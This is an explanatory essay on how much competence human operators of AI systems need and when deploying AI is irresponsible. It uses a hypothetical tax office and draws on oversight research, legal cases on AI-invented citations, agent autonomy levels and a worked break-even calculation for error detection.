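# Competence thresholds for human operators of AI systems, and when deployment becomes irresponsible

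## What an operator is and what competence means

A competence threshold for an AI system is the level of knowledge and skill below which a person should not operate or deploy the system for a given purpose. Societies set such thresholds for many other tools and substances. Drivers need a licence, for example, and pharmacists need a degree before they can dispense certain drugs. AI systems have no settled equivalent. Lawyers, engineers, psychologists and philosophers disagree about how high the threshold should be, and some doubt that safety should depend on the operator at all.

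A hypothetical tax office prepares returns for the public. Taxpayers send in payslips, receipts and mileage logs. An AI system uses these to draft a return, with a short note beside each entry giving the grounds for it. A clerk reviews the draft, corrects any errors and releases it, and the taxpayer then pays or receives whatever the return shows. The head of the office signed the contract to buy the system from a software company and decided which kinds of return it would draft.

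### Developer, deployer and operator

The software company is the developer, which builds and supplies the AI system. The office is the deployer, which decides to use the system and is accountable for that use. The clerk is the operator, the person who runs the system, reads its outputs and can accept, correct or stop them.

Legal usage differs a little. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "provider" for the developer and "deployer" for anyone who uses a system under their own authority, according to *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions. "Operator" in the Act covers the parties in the supply chain, including importers and distributors, but not the clerk. An Australian government guidance page, *9. Accountability*, uses "operators" for people like the clerk, who use the system, interpret its outputs and make decisions based on them.

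One person can hold two of these roles. A self-employed tax adviser who subscribes to the same system and reviews the drafts herself is both deployer and operator. The office would also count as a provider under the Act if it had commissioned the system and put it into service under its own name, although *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes uncertainty about how much control over outsourced development makes the customer a provider. Under Recital 83 of the Act, whoever holds several roles must meet the duties of each. A taxpayer who has a chatbot fill in her own return is not a deployer under the Act, which excludes personal, non-professional use, but she still decides to use the system and answers for the result.

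One person can hold more than one role inside the office as well. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats the people in its framework for human oversight as roles rather than individuals, so a radiologist who works with a diagnostic tool and also overrides its mistakes is both its user and its overseer. The same is true of the tax clerk. The Australian guidance separates responsibility for acting on a system's outputs, for monitoring its performance and for governing its data, and recommends that, where feasible, one person should not hold all three.

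### The parts of competence

Competence is the knowledge and skill that a person needs to judge a system's outputs, foresee its harms and intervene in time. This covers several abilities, and a person may have some without the others. An invented example of a draft tax return illustrates them. A nurse works at two hospitals in a country where she may deduct the cost of driving from one workplace to the other, but not from home to work. The draft deducts all her driving costs.

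The clerk has to know the rule to object. This is knowledge of the field, which a clerk working by hand would also need. Knowledge of how this particular system fails is separate. The system might handle payslips well but make mistakes on mileage logs that put both sorts of trip in one column, or it might keep using last year's rates for some weeks after a change. A clerk who has learned this checks the mileage first.

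Checking is a separate skill. The clerk has to open the log, separate the trips and redo the sum in the minutes available for each return. Nobody can redo every line of every return, so part of the skill is choosing which lines to redo. Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for this kind of monitoring: the right information is available, the overseer notices the relevant cues in it, and he or she interprets them correctly. The clerk can miss the nurse's error if any of the three is not met. The office may show him the draft but not the log. He may have the log but not look at it. Or he may see the two sorts of trip but mistake the difference for a quirk of her handwriting.

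The clerk also needs some idea of who gets hurt if the draft goes out. The nurse would owe the money back with interest if an audit found the deduction years later. An error in the other direction would cost her a refund, and she might never know. The system may also repeat the error for every nurse with two employers, which the clerk cannot see from one return. Foreseeing these harms takes some of both kinds of oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish: real-time oversight of single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which someone watches the results of many cases for drift and patterns.

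None of this helps if the clerk cannot check a return and act on what he finds. He needs enough time per return to do the check, permission to change an entry or hold the return back, and a supervisor who does not count each held return against him. The office controls these conditions, so a fully trained clerk may still be unable to act, and testing only his knowledge would not reveal the problem.

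### The conditions for effective oversight

The clerk's review is a form of human oversight, the monitoring of a system by people who can understand, override and stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, asked what makes such oversight effective. They take its main aim to be the mitigation of risk and work back from there to what the overseer must have. Their answer consists of four conditions, and an overseer is effective if and only if all of them hold:

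- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no such power, and neither does a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the decision situation. This includes what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. The knowledge need not be perfect.
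- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risks, with suitable regard for the interests of users and others.

Most of what the tax clerk needs falls under epistemic access. This includes knowing the tax rule, the system's weak spots and the likely victims of an error. Sterz and colleagues state that an overseer may need normative, social or cultural knowledge to assess some risks. Skill in checking belongs there too, since the clerk uses it to learn about the particular return, but it also draws on self-control because checking requires attention. Authority is the same as causal power. Time does not fit into a single category, because time pressure can undermine epistemic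 access and, in extreme cases, causal power as well.

Fitting intentions are not part of competence. A clerk may know the rule, spot the error and release the draft anyway because his bonus depends on the number of returns he finishes. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates while also correcting unfairness in the system that ranks them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to job design and suggests that satisfying work may make fitting intentions more likely, though designers cannot rule out ill will.

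Competence is deliberately left out of the definition. A competent person, roughly, knows what to do to accomplish a task and can do it. Sterz and colleagues therefore regard competence as something that helps an overseer meet the conditions and keep meeting them. They think effective oversight is unlikely without it, and perhaps impossible.

On Sterz and colleagues' account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. A clerk who gets a few seconds per return, and cannot learn in that time what is wrong with it, is therefore not morally responsible for the nurse's error, even if his initials are on the form. The account does not set a threshold, however. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues say an overseer has to be effective enough for the context but leave open how much is enough. Two people could accept all four conditions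 and still disagree about whether the clerk needs a law degree or a week's course.

### Three senses of "understanding"

People who demand competent operators often mean that operators should "understand" the system or its outputs, but the word has at least three meanings. It can mean knowing the arithmetic by which the model turns the nurse's papers into the text on the clerk's screen. It can mean knowing why the system gave this output, in this case which document and which rule led to the deduction. Or it can mean knowing whether the output is right, in this case whether the nurse may deduct that amount.

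A person can have one of these without the others. A clerk who adds up the mileage log himself can know that the deduction is wrong without knowing where the figure came from. Another clerk may read an accurate note explaining that the figure is the log's total, yet accept the deduction because he does not know the rule on commuting. If the system wrote the note, the note may also be wrong, like any other output. Gaube and colleagues caution that neither explanations nor transparency guarantee meaningful understanding or reliable intervention.

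Explanations are still useful. Sterz and colleagues list transparent algorithms, explanations of outputs and log files among the design features that can improve epistemic access. A note that points to the right page of the log helps the clerk find out faster whether the return is correct, which he must know before he releases it. Requiring him also to know how the model computes is a much stronger demand and needs a separate argument.

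How much an operator needs explanations depends on the task. A tax return mostly has a right answer, which the clerk can work out independently. But if the office used the system to predict which taxpayers will cheat next year, nobody could check the answer that day, and the operator would have to rely on the system's stated reasons or its past record. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that for many decisions under human oversight, the unbiased, true outcome is difficult or even impossible to identify.

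### Automation bias and AI literacy

An operator may know enough to catch an error and still let it pass because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a clerk might have a log open with a nurse's home address in every second line, yet release the draft because the system usually gets these things right.

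In psychology, Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, formally define automation bias as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two sorts of error. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, as the clerk does with the nurse's deduction. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, the draft leaves out an allowance that the nurse could claim, and the clerk checks only the entries listed. The AI Act defines automation bias more briefly as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a definition that Laux and Ruschemeier consider legally expedient but scientifically simplified. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also covers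 automation complacency, which occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

Automation bias differs from ignorance. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a commission error as one in which a clinician follows advice despite already having clinical information that contradicts it. A clerk who trusts the draft and has never heard of the commuting rule lacks competence in the plainest sense, and a lesson in tax law would help him, but a clerk who knows the rule and does not apply it needs a different remedy.

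AI literacy is general knowledge of what AI systems can do, how they fail and what harm they can cause. The AI Act also defines the term, and the amendments of July 2026 did not change the wording, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* confirms. AI literacy is distinct from knowledge of the field in which a system is used. Two more clerks in the office illustrate the difference, though neither has yet learned where this particular system tends to go wrong. One has thirty years of experience in tax law and would see the error in the draft at once if it occurred to her to look, but she assumes the system is as reliable as a calculator. The other has just finished a course on AI and can explain that such systems sometimes produce fluent text with invented facts. He will be suspicious of the draft but won't know where to look, because he doesn't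 know tax law well enough to say whether a nurse may deduct the drive to work.

What each of them still has to learn depends on what they already know. *AI literacy*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, treats the staff's previous knowledge as a decisive factor, along with the organisation's role and the risk. The office might also let the two work as a pair. Gaube and colleagues count both experts in the field and people specially trained in monitoring AI systems as possible overseers, so one person does not need to have all the knowledge.

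### Where the positions part

People disagree about how much of this must be in place before the office may responsibly use the system. On the strictest view, nobody should deploy what they cannot check, so an office whose clerks cannot tell a right return from a wrong one should not use the system to draft any. On a more graduated view, the competence required should rise with the system's capability (how difficult and how long the tasks are that it can complete), with the stakes and with cost. A return with one payslip would then call for less competence than the accounts of a shipping company. Others would rely for safety on the developer's design and the office's procedures and monitoring, because they think it unwise to depend so much on one clerk's attention. Still others hold that tested performance should decide. If the drafts prove good enough, they think access should be open, and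 that requiring expert operators would mostly keep help from people who cannot afford an accountant.

The disagreement is partly about facts. If competent clerks don't catch a larger share of the system's errors than other clerks do, there is much less reason to hold the strict view. It is also unclear whether a more capable system needs a more competent clerk, because its remaining errors are harder to find, or can be left to a less competent one, because there are fewer of them. Other open questions are why a hospital might require more of its operators than a tax office does, and whether competence can be tested and required by law, as the AI Act already does in outline for deployers of high-risk systems. People also disagree about which tests an office would have to fail before its decision to deploy counts as irresponsible rather than merely unwise.

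## The view that nobody should deploy what they cannot check

The strict view, that nobody should deploy what they cannot check, applies wherever a wrong output could hurt someone else. In the tax office, it would rule out using AI to draft returns for nurses with two employers until someone there knows the rule on commuting. Supporters think the decision to deploy is itself wrong, so the office is at fault from the first day, even if every return it sends out that month happens to be correct. The idea is much older than AI, and its earliest versions come from law.

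### Lack of skill as a fault

The second-century Roman jurist Gaius discussed a muleteer whose mules run out of control and crush someone else's slave. The passage appears in book 9, title 2 of the Digest, the Emperor Justinian's later compilation of legal writings. It concerns the Lex Aquilia, a statute on damage to property, which in Roman law included slaves. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Digest or Pandects*, the driver is liable for negligence if he lacked either the skill or the strength to hold the mules. Gaius reasons that people should not take on a task if they know, or "ought to know", that their own weakness will make it a danger to others.

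A driver whose mules bolt is at fault for having taken the reins at all, even if he is pulling on them as hard as he can. The jurist Ulpian reasoned the same way about a man who throws down too heavy a load and kills a slave, since the man could have carried less. The driver also cannot escape liability by saying that he thought himself strong enough, because the rule covers what he "ought to know". The head of the tax office is in a similar position if nobody there has ever checked whether the clerks can spot a wrong deduction.

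But the Roman jurists did not demand special skill for every task. Celsus counted lack of skill as fault when someone took on a job "as an expert", such as grazing calves, mending cloth or polishing gems (du Plessis 2022, *The Nature of the Mule*). A gem cutter had to pay if the stone broke through his lack of skill, but not if it broke because of a flaw in the stone, unless he had accepted that risk too. The jurists never drew up a complete list of skilled tasks and decided by context. Du Plessis notes that they wrote about donkeys as docile animals and treated horses and mules quite differently. The Roman rule therefore fits a tax office that sells its work as expert work, but it does not show that every use of an AI system requires an expert.

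The best-known English version is *Nettleship v Weston*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1971. Mrs Weston, a learner driver, mounted the kerb and hit a lamp post, and Mr Nettleship, who was teaching her, broke his kneecap. According to a case summary from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU), Lord Denning held that being a learner is no excuse in civil law. Lord Justice Salmon described the standard, at least towards people on or near the road, as that of the "reasonably competent and experienced driver". PolyU applies the same principle to hospitals, where a student practitioner must meet the same minimum level of competence as anyone else who treats the patient.

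One reason for a single standard is that the public usually cannot protect itself against a beginner's mistakes, as vLex's legal reference entry *Negligence* points out. A taxpayer likewise cannot know which clerk reviewed her return. Another reason is that a separate standard for beginners is hard to apply consistently. In the High Court of Australia's *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008), Chief Justice Gleeson observed that four lower-court judges had tried to apply the standard of an "inexperienced driver of ordinary prudence" to the same accident and reached four different results.

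*Nettleship* gives the strict view only limited support, because the court set a standard for how Mrs Weston drove without forbidding her to drive. Gleeson pointed out that nobody in the case had argued that she was negligent in taking the wheel. On the court's reasoning, a tax office could let a beginner review drafts as long as it paid for the mistakes. The strict view needs a rule about whether someone may undertake the task at all. Gleeson thought that such a rule also exists. Where an activity requires skill to be safe, he wrote, "undertaking the activity without the requisite skill may itself be a form of negligence".

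Section 299 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of US law on civil wrongs, contains a rule close to the one Gaius wrote. An act may be negligent if the person doing it lacks the competence that a reasonable man in his position would recognise as necessary to keep the act from creating an unreasonable risk of harm to another. Like Gaius's rule, it applies to people who fail to recognise their own limits. But it covers only unreasonable risks, and an unskilled clerk who reviews a tax return with one payslip may not create one.

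A driving instructor in Barbados told a pupil he was not ready for his test, but let him take it in the instructor's new van anyway. The pupil reversed into two poles. The magistrate rejected the instructor's claim for the repairs because the instructor had knowingly accepted the risk, and the Divisional Court upheld that result in *Hinkson v Holder* (1990). A head of office who assigns the drafts to a clerk with no knowledge of tax law would likewise have a weak claim against the clerk for the errors. The van belonged to the instructor, though, so the case does not settle what either man would have owed a stranger.

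### Evidence, ignorance and responsibility

Legal liability is weak evidence of moral wrong. In the classic case, from the 1830s, a badly built haystack belonging to an English farmer named Menlove caught fire and burned down a neighbour's cottages. Menlove said he had used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent man. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, quoted in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, thought that "the courts of Heaven" might forgive such a man even though his neighbours need not. Defenders of the strict view therefore need a moral argument to show that an incompetent deployer does something wrong and does not merely owe compensation.

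The philosopher W. K. Clifford supplied one in 1877 with a story about a shipowner. The owner has evidence that his ship may need expensive repairs, but he persuades himself that she is sound and sends her to sea full of emigrants. She sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him", in the words quoted by The Marginalian (2017). He would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Applied to the tax office, the argument goes as follows:

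1. Anyone who exposes others to harm on the strength of a belief must have sufficient evidence for it.
2. A clerk who releases a return acts on the belief that it is correct.
3. A clerk who cannot check the return, and has no other good evidence about it, lacks sufficient evidence.
4. Therefore he should not release it, even if it later turns out to be correct.

*The Ethics of Belief* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) explains Clifford's maxim that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". The first premise is narrower, so one can reject the maxim for harmless private beliefs and still accept the premise. Most of the dispute is about the third premise, because a clerk who cannot check a return may have other evidence, such as the system's past record. Clifford's shipowner also relied on a record, telling himself that the ship had come safely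 through many voyages and storms. Clifford thought the owner was stifling his doubts, since he had particular reasons to worry about this ship on this voyage. Similarly, a thousand correct drafts for people with one employer are poor evidence that the system will draft a correct return for a nurse with two.

Clifford's argument supports a duty to have evidence, and a duty to be competent only where getting that evidence requires competence. The shipowner did not need to be a shipwright himself, because he could have paid one to inspect the hull.

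Clifford also considered the objection that the action is wrong, not the belief, since an owner could feel certain and still have the ship examined. He agreed that the duty to examine holds whatever one believes, but he thought that a person who is already convinced cannot examine fairly. Automation bias is a similar problem. The clerk who assumes the draft is right before opening the mileage log is unlikely to read the log carefully.

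A deployer may also plead ignorance. If the head of the office did not know that the system mishandled mileage logs, it seems harsh to blame the head for the nurse's tax debt. The usual reply is that ignorance does not excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. He means well and does not know the danger, but he is at fault for not having kept up with the medical journals that would have taught him about it. For the tax office, the premises are that anyone who takes on a task that can hurt others has a duty to learn how it can go wrong, that the head could have learned this with reasonable effort before signing the contract, and that the harm came from something the head would then have known. It follows that the head cannot use ignorance as an excuse, although philosophers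 disagree about whether people in this position are to blame for the later act as well or only for the failure to learn.

Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), raises a harder objection, that the failure to learn may itself be innocent. If the head never suspected that there was anything to find out, ignorance excuses that failure too. Zimmerman concludes that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong, and that this is rarer than we tend to assume. Defenders of the strict view can answer that a person who never wonders whether a machine could make a mistake with other people's money already shows too little concern for them. They can also point out that very few deployers are still this innocent, because developers commonly warn customers that outputs may contain errors and the press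 has reported many. An office that has read the warning in its own contract and makes no enquiry has chosen to stay ignorant.

Another argument for the strict view concerns responsibility for the result. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) addresses the worry that nobody might be responsible for the harm that autonomous weapons cause. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects its use may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible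 for those effects.

If somebody should be able to answer for any harm a system does, and nobody can answer for what they had no means of understanding, then nobody should deploy a system that fails the tracing condition. This conclusion is weaker than the strict view, because "at least one human" could be an engineer at the software company. The strict view also needs the premise that the developer usually cannot foresee the system's effects in a particular place of use. That is plausible for the tax office. The company's engineers may know that the system misreads mileage logs, but they may never have heard of this country's commuting rule, and they do not know that many of the office's clients are nurses. The premise is less plausible when the developer built and tested the product for one narrow use.

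### How courts apply the duty to lawyers

Professional bodies and courts have applied a duty to check most openly in legal practice. Language models sometimes cite cases that do not exist, and lawyers have filed these citations. The American Bar Association's ethics committee said in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, that lawyers need not become experts in generative AI but must have a reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limits of the particular tool they use, either through their own study or by drawing on people who know it. A lawyer who relies on the tool's output without an appropriate degree of independent verification may breach the duty of competence.

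In the committee's view, how much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Its example is a lawyer who uses a system to summarise many long contracts. If the lawyer has already compared the system's summaries of a smaller set with the originals and found them accurate, he or she need not read every contract in full. A strict reader of Clifford might object that some summary in the larger set could still be wrong. The opinion is advisory, and each US state sets its own rules.

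The English Divisional Court was stricter about legal research in *Ayinde* in June 2025, when it dealt with two cases together. In one, a junior barrister had drafted a claim against the London Borough of Haringey over housing for a homeless man, and it cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for about £90 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on somebody else's AI research, have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before they use it to advise a client or address a court. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, but decided not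 to start proceedings.

These rulings have not stopped people from filing invented material. By the spring of 2026, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, listed more than 1,000 court decisions on such filings, many of them involving people who represented themselves. Penalties have also grown. In *Mata v Avianca*, the first such case to become widely known, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. In *Lacey v State Farm* in 2025, a court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. In a later dispute over an Oregon winery, lawyers had to pay roughly $110,000 in penalties and costs.

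The cases show that courts will enforce a duty to check. They are weaker evidence for a high threshold of competence, because the lawyers failed to check whether the cited cases existed, which takes a few minutes and almost no legal skill. It is harder to notice that the system has cited a real case for something the judges never decided, because the reader has to understand the judgment. The tax clerk's checks also vary in difficulty. Anybody can look up this year's mileage rate, but only a person who knows the commuting rule can see that the nurse's deduction is too large.

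### Experts within reach

Opinion 512 allows lawyers to rely on others for part of their understanding, and engineers have adopted a similar principle. *Ethically Aligned Design*, the ethics guidelines of the engineering association IEEE, includes *Competence* among its general principles. Developers must specify the knowledge and skill needed for safe operation, and operators must meet those requirements. However, an operator "need not be an expert in all the pertinent domains" as long as he or she makes sure before starting that people with the necessary expertise are available. The guidelines also call on organisations that operate such systems to write down who is qualified to operate them, what training operators need and when operators may have to override the system.

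This makes the strict view much easier to follow. A small office could employ clerks with modest training and have a tax lawyer available by telephone, but this works only if the clerks know when to call. A clerk who has never heard of the commuting rule would see nothing odd in the nurse's return and would release it without calling. The IEEE guidelines treat knowing when to question or overrule a system as even more crucial for operators than knowing how it reaches its decisions. So operators themselves need a minimum of competence, which is the ability to recognise the cases they cannot judge. The office can lower this minimum with a rule that sends every return with two employers to the lawyer, but whoever writes that rule must have the knowledge that the clerk lacks.

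### Systems that nobody fully understands

Critics of the strict view object that nobody fully understands a large neural network. It computes its output from billions of numbers set through training, and engineers who can inspect all of them still often cannot explain why a given input led to a given sentence. If responsible use required that kind of understanding, nobody could use such a system responsibly, and the threshold would not help distinguish good operators from bad ones.

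Defenders reply that the duty has always been to be able to tell that the output is right, which is the only one of the three senses of understanding that matters, and that it never required knowledge of the mechanism. Gaius asked whether the muleteer could hold his mules, not whether he could explain why mules bolt. The American Bar Association's committee asks lawyers to know what a tool can and cannot do. The IEEE guidelines are less consistent. They call for operators who can understand how systems reach their decisions and the logic on which the systems rely, but they also concede that machine learning may leave no clear record of the steps and that operators may be unable to read any records that exist. Many careful operators could not meet the first demand if it were read literally. It is more reasonable to require them to know when to overrule the system.

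The reply is convincing for checking outputs but less convincing for foreseeing harms, which is the other half of the duty. People had worked with mules for centuries before Gaius wrote, so a driver could know their temper without any theory of it. The tax clerk has worked with his system for some months, and the developer may change it overnight. Without understanding the mechanism, he can foresee mainly the failures that somebody has already seen. If an update made the system treat all nurses as self-employed, he would have had no reason to expect the error, though he could still catch it by checking the drafts. Opacity therefore makes checking more important, and the strict view is in real difficulty where checking is also impossible.

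Sometimes checking is possible but takes too long. The office cannot redo every return, but it can redo a random sample. If the clerks fully rework 300 randomly chosen returns and find no errors, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent, because at a rate of 1 per cent a sample of that size would be free of errors only about one time in twenty. This is good evidence about the returns as a whole. It is little evidence about nurses with two employers if the sample included only three of them, and any errors in returns outside the sample remain uncorrected. Sampling reduces the amount of competent labour needed, but somebody in the office must still be able to rework the 300 returns correctly.

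In other uses, such as predicting which taxpayers will cheat next year, the answer comes only later, when the tax authority's audits confirm or refute some of the predictions. But if the authority audits only the people the system flagged, nobody learns how many cheats the system missed, and its record looks better than it should.

Sometimes nobody can find out whether an output was right until the harm is done, or ever. Someone who holds the strict view can then forbid the use. That is consistent, but it goes too far if the alternative is an official's hunch about who will cheat. Nobody can check the hunch either, so the rule seems to forbid both. Alternatively, they can accept evidence about the system in place of evidence about the particular output. The strict view then comes close to the view that well-tested performance can justify using a system without understanding it.

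Some of the duty remains under the second option. Somebody still has to judge whether the tests resemble the actual use, which takes knowledge of both the field and testing. Somebody must also be able to say who would suffer from a wrong prediction, and to stop the system if complaints begin to show a pattern. Where no one can tell a right output from a wrong one, the office can limit how it uses the outputs. It could use the predictions to choose which files a clerk opens but not to withhold refunds, because a clerk can close an honest taxpayer's file again, while a family that goes without its refund for a year may fall behind on the rent.

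## The view that required competence should rise with capability, stakes and cost

Supporters of a graduated standard would match the operator's required competence to the system's capability, the stakes and the running cost. They think the strict view is too demanding for low-risk uses, since it applies however small the harm. It rules out drafts that nobody in the tax office can check, even if a typical error would cost the client only five dollars. Under a graduated standard, a short course might be enough for the simplest returns. Driving licences already work this way, since a car licence does not cover driving a heavy lorry.

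### Licences matched to the system

*Licensing Powerful and Complex AI*, a short 2021 post from Stanford Law School, presents an early version of this view. It argues that the more powerful and complex an AI application is, the stronger the need for a licence to develop and operate it. Power means the computing resources needed to run the application. Complexity covers the type of machine learning it uses, weaknesses such as bias, and whether it can explain its outputs. Individuals would receive licences based on their qualifications and could lose them for misconduct. The post also recommends an international treaty so that the standard applies across borders. In its example, a court could assign liability more easily if a hospital used a cancer-diagnosis application without a licence, so few hospitals would take the risk.

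Computing resources are a rough measure of danger, because software that renders animated films can need far more of them than software that calculates a drug dose. Cancer diagnosis calls for caution mainly because a wrong answer can harm the patient. Stanford Law School's post treats how an application is used as one benchmark of whether it is powerful and complex, so stakes are already part of the scale, although the rule mentions only power and complexity.

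*The Competence Gate* (2026), a position paper published on a blog, applies the idea to chatbots for the general public. Users would have to demonstrate their competence to a body independent of the AI industry, and they would need a higher qualification for more dangerous systems. The model is firearms licensing in countries such as Japan, Canada and Germany, where applicants complete training, pass a safe-handling test and are screened for fitness. The authorities there license a hunting rifle on easier terms than an automatic weapon. Users of a chatbot confined to one subject would similarly need a lower qualification than users of a general-purpose system that remembers them between conversations.

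To pass the test, an operator would need to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and be in the habit of checking answers, even confidently worded and welcome ones. The tax office's veteran would fail on checking, because she trusts the system as she would a calculator, and her colleague fresh from the AI course would fail on subject knowledge.

The paper leaves the design of the test to a later paper. Its main evidence is a list of deaths and other harms that followed conversations with chatbots, many of them involving teenagers or people with a mental illness. These cases are a reason to protect vulnerable users, but they don't show that a competence test would have protected them better than an age limit or a more careful chatbot. The paper also locates the danger in the user and not in the tool, but licensing some systems more strictly than others makes sense only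 if systems differ in how much damage an incompetent user can do with them.

### From operator to observer

More capable systems can also do more of the work without anyone watching. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human input. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the role the user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In this list, "operator" means only a user who directs all of the work.

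At the lowest level, a clerk in the tax office would prepare the nurse's return himself and ask the agent to add up the mileage log. As a collaborator, he would split the return with the agent and could take over its share at any time. As a consultant, he would answer the agent's questions, such as which hospital is the nurse's main workplace, and could request changes but not make them himself. As an approver, he would hear from the agent only when it was stuck or needed his consent to something important, such as filing the return. As an observer, he could read a log of what the agent had done, and his only control would be a switch that stops everything.

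The essay is about how to design agents and does not set a standard of competence for users, but the roles clearly demand different abilities. A clerk who prepares the return himself has to know tax law. An approver does less work but may have a harder judgement to make, because he has to decide within moments whether to approve a finished return that he did not prepare. An approver who agrees to everything is in effect an observer, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems at this level. It also points out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money poses much the same risk as one that earns money on its own.

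An observer cannot correct any single return, however much tax law he knows. At that level of autonomy, whoever decides that the agent can safely run alone has to apply most of the competence before it starts. In the tax office this is the head, who may never look at a return. Greater autonomy therefore shifts part of the competence requirement from the operator to the deployer.

The essay treats an agent's autonomy as a choice the developer makes, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent can still ask before every step. The lowest level of autonomy suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver's level suits large numbers of low-stakes decisions. An office can therefore respond to higher stakes by choosing a less autonomous agent, but it can't then hire less competent clerks, because at the lowest level they do most of the work themselves.

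The essay also proposes a way to measure how much help an agent needs. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks with no human involvement, then gradually adds help from a standby user until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. An independent body could then certify the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may work, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or surroundings changed. These certificates would go to developers and would not measure the competence of an office's staff, but an office could borrow the method by using its own clerks as the standby users. If the agent reached the chosen rate with the tax lawyer's help but not with a clerk's, the clerk would not yet be competent enough to work with it.

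### The break-even detection rate

A simple calculation shows how the required competence depends on stakes and cost. It uses the detection rate, *d*, which is the share of a system's errors that the operator catches before they do harm. Suppose that a draft return is worth *v* to the office, costs *r* to produce and costs *c* to check. A share *e* of the drafts contain an error, and each error that the clerk misses causes a loss of *L*. The average net benefit of a return is then:

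v − r − c − e × (1 − d) × L

The last term is the expected loss from uncaught errors. The break-even detection rate, written d*, is the detection rate at which the net benefit is exactly zero. At that point e × (1 − d) × L equals v − r − c. Dividing both sides by e × L and rearranging gives:

d* = 1 − (v − r − c) / (e × L)

The figures in this example are invented. Each draft return is worth $50 to the office and costs $1 to produce and $20 of the clerk's time to check, so the office gains $29 per draft before errors. The system makes an error in 5 per cent of drafts, and an uncaught error costs $2,000. If nobody caught any errors, they would cost an average of $100 per draft. The break-even detection rate, the share of errors the clerk must catch for the office not to lose money, is therefore 1 − 29/100, or 0.71.

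In 1,000 returns, the system makes 50 errors, and the gain before the cost of errors is $29,000. A clerk who catches 60 per cent of the errors misses 20, which cost $40,000 and leave a net loss of $11,000. A clerk who catches 80 per cent misses only 10, which leaves a net gain of $9,000.

Suppose the office buys a more expensive model that costs $20 per draft and makes just as many errors. The gain before errors falls to $10 per return, and the break-even rate rises to 0.90 because less money is available to cover the same harm from errors.

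Suppose instead that the office gets a model that costs the same but makes errors in only 1 per cent of drafts. Even if the clerk misses every error, the expected loss is $20 per return, which is less than the gain of $29, so there is no competence threshold.

The office may respond to this success by giving the better model harder work. On returns where an uncaught error costs $20,000, the expected loss is $200 per return if no errors are caught, and the break-even rate is about 0.86. This holds *v* fixed at $50, which is somewhat unrealistic because clients with more at stake usually pay more. If the office charged $100 for these returns, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.6. If checking each return also cost $60, it would rise to about 0.8.

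These figures support the graduated view on stakes, but only indirectly on capability. A clerk checking the original model's work on the same $20,000 returns would need a detection rate of about 0.97, so the better model lowers the threshold for any given kind of return. The threshold rises with capability only if people trust more capable systems with more dangerous work. The formula also doesn't measure how much skill a clerk needs to catch the required share of errors. If the better model's remaining errors are subtler, catching 0.86 of them might take more skill than catching 0.97 of the original's.

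The calculation also assumes that the office would otherwise turn the client away. If it could instead earn $10 per return by having the clerk draft by hand, using the system would have to earn at least that much, and the detection rate needed in the original case would rise from 0.71 to 0.81.

Averages can also hide a group of people whom the system serves badly. Suppose 10 of the 50 errors affect nurses with two employers. A clerk who doesn't know the commuting rule could release all 10 and still pass, because catching the other 40 gives him a detection rate of 0.80. An office that uses the formula should therefore apply it separately to each kind of return.

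### When somebody else bears the loss

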